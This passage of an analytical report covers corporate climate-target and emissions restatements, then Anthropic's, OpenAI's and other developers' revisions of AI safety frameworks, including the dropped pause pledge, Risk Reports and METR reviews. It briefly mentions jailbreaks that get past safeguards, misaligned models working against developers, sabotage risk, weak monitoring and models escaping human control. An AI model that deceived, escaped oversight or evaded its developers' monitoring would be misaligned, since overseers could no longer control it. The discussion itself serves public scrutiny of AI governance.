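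Upward restatements became more common after 2021 by 3.6 percentage points and downward ones by 3.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. This looks more like companies correcting their figures in general than trying to move them in one direction. Upward restatements were typically larger, though, with a median of 22% compared with 12% for downward ones.

### Better measurement or self-serving revision?

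Cohen and Rouen argue that because companies' original emissions figures were too low more often than too high, some of the understatements may not have been errors. Honest mistakes would also produce this imbalance, which weakens the argument. A company that is learning to measure its emissions will mostly discover sources it had left out, such as a forgotten warehouse or a leaking pipe, and each discovery raises the old figure.

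This effect can be large for value-chain (Scope 3) emissions. Researchers at the University of Cologne studied the reports of 600 listed European companies and found that total reported emissions rose by more than 400% between 2020 and 2023. According to BlueSky Education's *Better reporting drives sharp rise in companies' emissions*, none of the 15 categories of Scope 3 emissions rose by nearly as much. The total rose so sharply because companies had started reporting on more categories. A company that adds categories has to add them to its base year too, or its emissions will appear to have risen sharply.

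But better measurement probably doesn't explain all the revisions. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, a preprint of the S&P 500 study, found that changes in measurement methods did not explain which figures companies revised. In OneStop ESG's *Interview with Professor Ethan Rouen*, Rouen complains that companies are opaque about changes to their methods and don't explain errors. If he is right, a researcher who relies on the reasons companies give would also miss some honest improvements in measurement.

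The strongest evidence of deliberate misreporting concerns current emissions, not restated ones. *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don't Fix Emissions*, from the Foster School of Business, describes a study by Carter Sampson, Shawn Shi and Brandon Gipper, which found that companies tended to underreport their emissions for the four years after damaging news about their climate record. The researchers found no general increase in sales of polluting facilities or investment in cleaner ones that would explain the lower figures, and the few companies that did take such steps did not underreport. Reported emissions fell most after the most prominent scandals. The pattern fits manipulation well, though some companies may have cut emissions in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as running their plants differently.

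A company that underreports its emissions could appear to be meeting its climate target without revising the target or its base year. Outsiders might find out only if the company later corrected its figures, and the deadline could have passed by then.

Assurance, in which a company hires an outside firm to check its figures, seems to help only sometimes. Aobdia and colleagues found that companies with assurance before 2021 made fewer upward restatements afterwards, which suggests that their original figures were more complete. The S&P 500 preprint found that assurance did not explain how likely a revision was. Sampson and colleagues found that assurance reduced underreporting only when the board actively oversaw the process, perhaps because the managers who hire the outside firm are often the ones who want a low figure.

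An upward restatement can also be followed by real cuts. In Aobdia and colleagues' study, companies that raised their figures after the SEC's request later invested more in reducing Scope 1 emissions, while those that lowered their figures did not. A company that only wanted to make its progress look better would have had little reason to spend the money. Still, an outsider usually can't tell whether a particular company's restatement is self-serving without seeing the calculations behind the original and restated figures.

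### What reporting rules require

Two sets of reporting rules deal directly with revised targets, but many companies don't have to follow either. IFRS S2, the climate standard issued by the International Sustainability Standards Board in 2023, requires a company to disclose and explain any revisions to a target. It is mandatory only where national law or a regulator has adopted it. Australia, for example, has adopted its own version.

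The 2023 text of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards goes further. It requires a company to disclose changes to its targets, metrics and methods, with the reasons and the effect on comparability. It also forbids a company to change a climate target's baseline unless the target or the reporting boundary has changed significantly. The company must then explain how the new baseline affects the target and its reported progress. The food manufacturer would find it hard to present its added leaks as a change of boundary, and a reader could ask what justified raising the 2019 figure.

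The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 3.7.2026 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) simplifies these standards. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, explains in its *Log of Amendments* (2025) that a general requirement called GDR-T governs targets in the revised set and also provides the framing for climate targets. Companies must use the revised set for financial years starting in 2027 or later, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). For 2026 they can use either version, so a reader has to check which one a company used before deciding that it left something out.

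The revision also relaxed the reporting rules for subsidiaries that a company buys or sells during the year (Grant Thornton, 2026). This will save companies work, but it applies to the deals that make emissions hard to compare.

Far fewer companies now have to report under the European rules. According to INC's *EU* (2026), a trade body's summary of the new law, the rules cover European companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, as well as some foreign companies with large European sales. They don't require smaller companies to explain changes to their climate targets.

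The United States has no equivalent federal requirement in force. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks and stopped defending it in court a year later. In May 2026 it proposed repealing the entire rule, according to WSOC-TV's *SEC moves to repeal rule*. Aobdia and colleagues' data end in 2023, so they don't show whether companies became less careful after the threat of SEC regulation faded.

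California requires companies that do business there and have annual revenues above $1 billion to report their emissions. The state's regulator estimates that this covers nearly 2,600 companies. They must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions first, then Scope 3 emissions starting in 2027, and face penalties of up to $500,000 a year if they don't comply. Successive reports should make changes in emissions figures easier to spot, but outsiders will still have to look elsewhere for a company's target.

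### Net Zero Tracker's five practices

Tatlow recommends five practices that any company could adopt without waiting for a law:

1. Put a one-page summary at the front of the sustainability report, covering the targets, current emissions and material changes since the last report.
2. Explain in plain language what has changed and why.
3. Use the same terms for revisions from year to year.
4. Keep old versions of targets available to the public.
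5. Give a change as much visibility as the original announcement.

The one-page summary would have made most of Tatlow's examples easier to find. Shell would have had to list its abandoned 2035 target at the front of the report, and Wells Fargo couldn't have relied on a dropdown menu. But the company decides which changes are material and how to describe them. A company that replaced a 20% cut by 2020 with a 30% cut by 2030 could truthfully list a bigger target. This kind of weakening would be much easier to see if the summary also gave the emissions allowed each year under the old and new targets.

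Keeping old targets public is probably the most reliable of the five disclosures, because it doesn't depend on the company's judgement about what matters. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 320 companies' 2020 targets disappeared from their CDP responses. If the old targets had stayed public, readers could have seen that they existed and asked what happened to them. To find out, readers would also need each company to publish a final result for every target, including those it had replaced.

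Plain explanations of changes would have helped with UBS, whose "more ambitious" date was ten years later than its old one. Using consistent terms would help less, and mostly people searching many reports at once. Publicizing a weaker target as prominently as the original could reach far more people than the other practices, but companies have the least reason to do it. It is possible, since Volvo Cars issued a press release about its weaker target.

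None of the five disclosures would reliably expose a company that sells a polluting factory without recalculating its base-year emissions. The target hasn't changed, so the company has no revision to announce and no old version to archive. Readers would need a yearly list of the businesses the company had bought and sold, with the base-year emissions of each and the company's reason for recalculating or not.

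## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. It now commits to delaying a model only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when every competitor close to it has strong safeguards too.

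The new version is weaker because it requires less of Anthropic for the same models, and Anthropic doesn't really deny this. People still argue about whether the old promise was as firm as it sounded, and whether the company had good reasons to drop it.

### The pledge before 2026

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, it needed the matching group of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, is for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic lacked the safeguards its models required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it had them.

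The policy had one narrow exception concerning competitors. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the exception in a footnote.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pledge. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the new version let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve interim measures. These were quicker substitutes that gave "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an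 isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate.

The change was a sensible correction if the substitutes protected people as well as the original safeguards. But Anthropic's own executives judged whether the substitutes met that standard, and a pause was now a last resort.

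The same version widened the exception based on competitors' actions. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Some smaller changes made it harder to say when a pause would be due. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that the new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's explanation that short deadlines led to rushed tests is plausible, and three days hardly matters, but the company still relaxed a deadline after missing it. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.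 Anthropic thought defining them in advance would add needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct groups.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers. Anthropic had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covers an expert engineer who decides to steal a model for money.

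Anthropic argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have met the older, broader standard in time.

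### When Anthropic now promises to delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. At the higher thresholds, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, and should probably have security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

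The promise to delay is in an appendix, and it applies only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 these are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
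- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has two rivals a month behind it, one with excellent safeguards and the other with almost none. Anthropic has no significant lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay, however dangerous it thinks its own model is. This is probably the most realistic case, since it takes only one careless company. The 2024 exception could also have released Anthropic from its pledge here, but the company would have had to invoke it. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't match them, and it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do.

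A third clause covers a competitor that adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match. In that case, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic weakened its promise about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any it already had. The company also removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without giving a reason.

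### Reports, graded goals and outside reviewers

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for dropping the pledge. One is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, the company has to estimate the overall level of risk, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to go ahead, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

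Anthropic could therefore publish a report finding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that the public would react nearly as strongly to such a report as to a pause.

The second document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself. The company says the goals are "not hard commitments", but it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't meet it. That promise directly addresses the problem of companies loosening targets when they fall behind.

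The record looks good so far, although Anthropic is assessing its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027 but finished in October 2026. An earlier, easier goal only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security projects, and in April the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Anthropic also keeps completed and altered goals on a public page, which few companies do with old climate targets.

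The policy automatically requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, although the trust can also find that a report is too heavily redacted. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review whenever the trust asks for one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to otherwise restrict what they publish. A critical review has no automatic consequence for the model.

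### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. The history below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the last column is an assessment of each change.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; notes that Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Unclear |
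| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the research threshold again; shows unredacted reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

In version 3.1, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed situations. This does not commit it to pause, and Anthropic presents the sentence as a clarification of a freedom it already had.

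The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 includes more weapons because they only have to be about as destructive as COVID-19. But a model must now be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists through the whole process, from design to release, which is a much higher bar than significant help. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about, though biologists could dispute that. It isn't clear whether a given model would cross the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

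The research threshold matters more for the pause, because crossing it makes a model "highly capable". Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic could replace all its research scientists and engineers with AI at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that the increase is probably due to AI's contribution to research and progress is likely to speed up further.

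Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. A tool that makes researchers twice as productive might speed up progress by much less.

Version 3.4 also specifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely keeps progress at its usual pace. For example, if progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI tools, the tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count. Anthropic argues that a steady pace doesn't suggest runaway self-improvement, which the threshold is meant to detect. This makes sense, but it sets a higher bar than counting such a doubling would. The company also now compares progress with the fastest sustained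 pace it saw before AI contributed much, whereas version 3.0 used the pace of 2018 to 2024. If that fastest pace was above the 2018–2024 average, the change raises the bar again.

The change in who sees unredacted reports is a clearer weakening. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to spread through a growing company. But fewer employees can now notice that a public report has left out something important.

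### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote the post in a personal capacity and published it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many people in AI safety discuss the subject. Anthropic and GovAI make several of the same arguments.

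The first premise is that Anthropic never gave up its right to revise the policy. Karnofsky writes that the company had always flagged that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. This fits the 2024 text well, but it fits the 2023 text's exception for competitors less well, because that exception required an imminent global catastrophe. A competitor with ordinary commercial motives and mediocre safeguards would not have triggered it.

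Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company says this had not yet happened when it published version 3.0, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

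This argument is stronger if the pause would last a year or more and a much less careful developer is close behind Anthropic. A pause of a few weeks might set Anthropic back only a little, and if the next company is about as careful, little safety is lost when it takes the lead. Any leading developer could use the same argument, and if they all believe it, none of them will ever pause. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but say a pause might help to solve it by giving a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious.

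Another premise is that the thresholds turned out to be hard to measure. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but this didn't show that they were dangerous either. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

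This is a good reason to change the thresholds, but it doesn't obviously justify dropping the pause. A cautious developer could treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic says it did when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The new promise to delay has the same problem, because it depends on a single threshold that Anthropic rewrote twice in five months and says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

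Anthropic also says that a company acting alone may be unable to meet the highest standards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If so, Anthropic would at some point have had to pause indefinitely, use its exception, or define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could meet them. It says the last option would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

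Williams and Freund argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model hadn't quite crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. They expect Anthropic to find it easier to be honest now that less is at stake. Their initial reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

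But Anthropic could have published Risk Reports and also kept a promise to pause, with a clearly worded exception for competitors. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other firm commitments it could have made with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

### What the text allowed and what people were told

Some of the objections to version 3.0 depend on what the old policy said, and others on how Anthropic presented it.

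The old pledge was not quite unconditional, because its text included the exception for competitors. But the 2024 version put the exception in a footnote, and Anthropic's summaries tended to leave it out, so it is understandable that other people read the pledge as unconditional. Anthropic's changelog entry for that version mentions "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", without the exception, and the sentence still appears in the changelog of version 3.4. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company writes that its earlier policy committed it to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

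The two sides partly agree about what people were told. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making a commitment it couldn't later abandon. He also concedes that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct it. They also note that some people think the original commitment was stronger than its defenders now suggest.

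Anthropic's own staff helped create the impression. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who was involved in drafting the policy, published a LessWrong post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. People who wanted a pause in AI development could reasonably have taken the policy as a substitute for one.

It's harder to show how many people acted on the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, but he doesn't say how many of them had the pause in mind. Outside the company, eleven other developers adopted similar frameworks, and legislators drew on them. Williams and Freund worry that some of those developers will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything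 like the Risk Reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument, and then decides for itself what a good argument is. His conclusion seems right for most releases. The main firm limits left are the ASL-3 protections and the two situations in which Anthropic has to delay, and those situations may never arise.

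The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint in the autumn of 2026, listing version 3.0 among several reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions. In a reply summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. One was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. That is some evidence that Anthropic will delay a release even when no rule requires it. But the argument about flexibility doesn't answer Calvin's complaint, because removing any commitment gives a company more flexibility.

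### Did Anthropic change the pledge as it began to bind?

Anthropic's own account partly supports this objection. The company says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which would have required safeguards it might not be able to build. You could call this responsible planning, since a company that waits until it has broken a promise is in a worse position, but you could also argue that a promise to pause was only ever going to matter at those higher levels.

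The best evidence concerns automated research. Version 2.2 set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The nearest replacement was a much higher threshold, compressing two years of progress into one.

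In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as that announcement. Anthropic judged that the threshold didn't require the report, but when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had separately promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did much of the work the old rule would have required for Opus 4.6, but the policy no longer requires the same kind of case for later models.

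Version 3.0 came out in the same month as a public clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GovAI's analysis connects the two, and the timing alone is not evidence that one caused the other. The announcement does cite an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason the old policy no longer worked.

Anthropic announced the rewrite openly and explained it at length, but the announcement doesn't use the word "pause". Karnofsky says more about what happened to the promise to pause, and calls the move away from it the biggest change in the new version.

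### What METR found

METR, the non-profit that compared twelve frameworks, has now reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which gives some evidence of how the new system works in practice. In its first review, in May, METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. METR published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Outside criticism seems to have improved the report, even though the policy didn't yet require any review.

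The second report appeared in August. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese news site ITmedia. Anthropic probably would not have done this if it used these reports only for reassurance.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk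 is low will weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic's reports may not detect the change.

They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review and makes the narrow conditions for an automatic review look like a mistake.

The October reviewers had less independence than Anthropic has set out for compulsory reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't veto or redact anything, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR expected different terms in future, and by November it had at least gained the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

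In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a harder problem for the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

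METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. The threshold requires a doubling, so the central estimate almost exactly meets it. But the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's baseline may not match METR's. This uncertainty supports Anthropic's claim that thresholds are hard to measure. It also means that the company's own judgement could decide whether its promise to delay applies, which is the same conflict of interest that the new policy was supposed to reduce.

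Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration down. The reports have still told the public a lot. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a later post on the August report, that early scepticism about the reports was wrong, because they disclose so much. A promise to pause would not have produced any of this information, at least until Anthropic had to pause.

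### A delay without a pledge

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic took steps close to the pause it had stopped promising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future models.

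Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it had to meet before training its next generation of models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but now argues for slowing it down.

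Nothing in version 3.4 clearly required this delay. The delay shows that Anthropic could hold back on its own for six weeks and remain competitive, in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This weakens the argument that a company pausing alone must lose the lead, but only for short pauses, and the old pledge could have required a pause of unknown length.

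Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the standard it has to meet, and can change either. If it starts training in January before its new safeguards are finished, it may not break any commitment in its policy. The company does plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

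## How have other AI developers revised their safety frameworks?

Six developers besides Anthropic have published more than one version of a safety framework: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared ten pairs of consecutive versions from these six, using texts available by September 2026, and counted the commitments that each revision loosened, tightened or added.

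| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
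| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, second draft to August 2025 | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In seven of the ten revisions, the developer loosened more commitments than it tightened. But these counts weight every commitment equally, so dropping a promise to hold a meeting twice a year counts as much as dropping a promise to withhold a dangerous model. The wording of the commitments therefore matters more than the totals.

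### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. It said it rewrote the framework partly because it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it had to design safeguards as well as measure abilities. It also said it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could repeat quickly.

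Some of OpenAI's changes added requirements. The company now has to write a Capabilities Report before it releases a covered model and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report with evidence that the protections work. It also began to track AI self-improvement as a separate danger.

OpenAI also narrowed its framework's scope by removing persuasion, because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company announced the change, and its usage rules still ban political manipulation. But those rules don't require OpenAI to test how persuasive a model is or to withhold it from release.

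OpenAI also changed its limit on releases. It had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new framework has no medium level. OpenAI wrote in its change log that the low and medium levels were "not operationally involved" in its work, although the medium level had set the limit on releases. The company now releases a more dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

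OpenAI makes a better argument elsewhere in the change log, where it says its old practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model was flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on such a test and still answer them for someone who finds a jailbreak. Replacing the test was reasonable, but OpenAI also stopped rating the result on a scale and now relies on an unscaled judgement.

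One of OpenAI's less visible changes is in a footnote. If a model is below the High threshold, the company will "ordinarily" add no safety measures to the models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it, unless it has reason to believe they are significantly more capable. Distilling means training a model to imitate another, usually larger one. Fine-tuning means training a model further, often on a narrower subject, and quantizing means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. Zhu classes the footnote as a weakening and found no mention of it in the twelve-item change log.

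The exemption makes sense for a quantized copy, which can rarely do anything the original couldn't. The exemption is riskier for fine-tuned models. If OpenAI took a model just below the High threshold in biology and trained it on virology papers, the new model could cross the threshold, but OpenAI might have no reason to believe so until it ran the tests. The framework does cover distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company has to check for such increases to find them.

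### Outside access to OpenAI's models

In the 2023 version, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. Under the 2025 version, it works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible", so it could follow the new text without letting any outsider test a model. The change log doesn't mention this change either.

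In practice, OpenAI has since gone further than the text requires. In September 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz gives some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

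This is still less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them.

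OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. If it does, the agreements may be a first step towards what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but worries that OpenAI is retreating from the promise.

### Competitor clauses

Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards against a danger if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival did. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

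OpenAI's change log describes the competitor clause as a way to "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found no such provision in the 2023 version of the framework. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be fixed, as in OpenAI's biology threshold, which uses the tools available in 2021. A competitor clause uses rivals' models as the baseline, so the baseline risk rises whenever a rival becomes less careful.

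The argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards can burden the company without making the world much safer if a rival lacks them. For example, if a rival's model will explain to anyone how to make a known biological weapon, a terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead.

Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI, find this intuitively reasonable but doubt that developers can apply it reliably. A developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't yet say whether the model had definitely crossed a threshold. A developer knows much less about a rival's model than about its own, and it may not be able to see some of the rival's safeguards.

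Even with perfect information, the answer depends on the type of danger. The risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model. A second careless developer could nearly double the risk of a model escaping human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

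Small increases can also add up. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each decide that a 5% increase in the total risk is too small to matter. Each may be right about its own decision, but the total risk ends up 63% higher.

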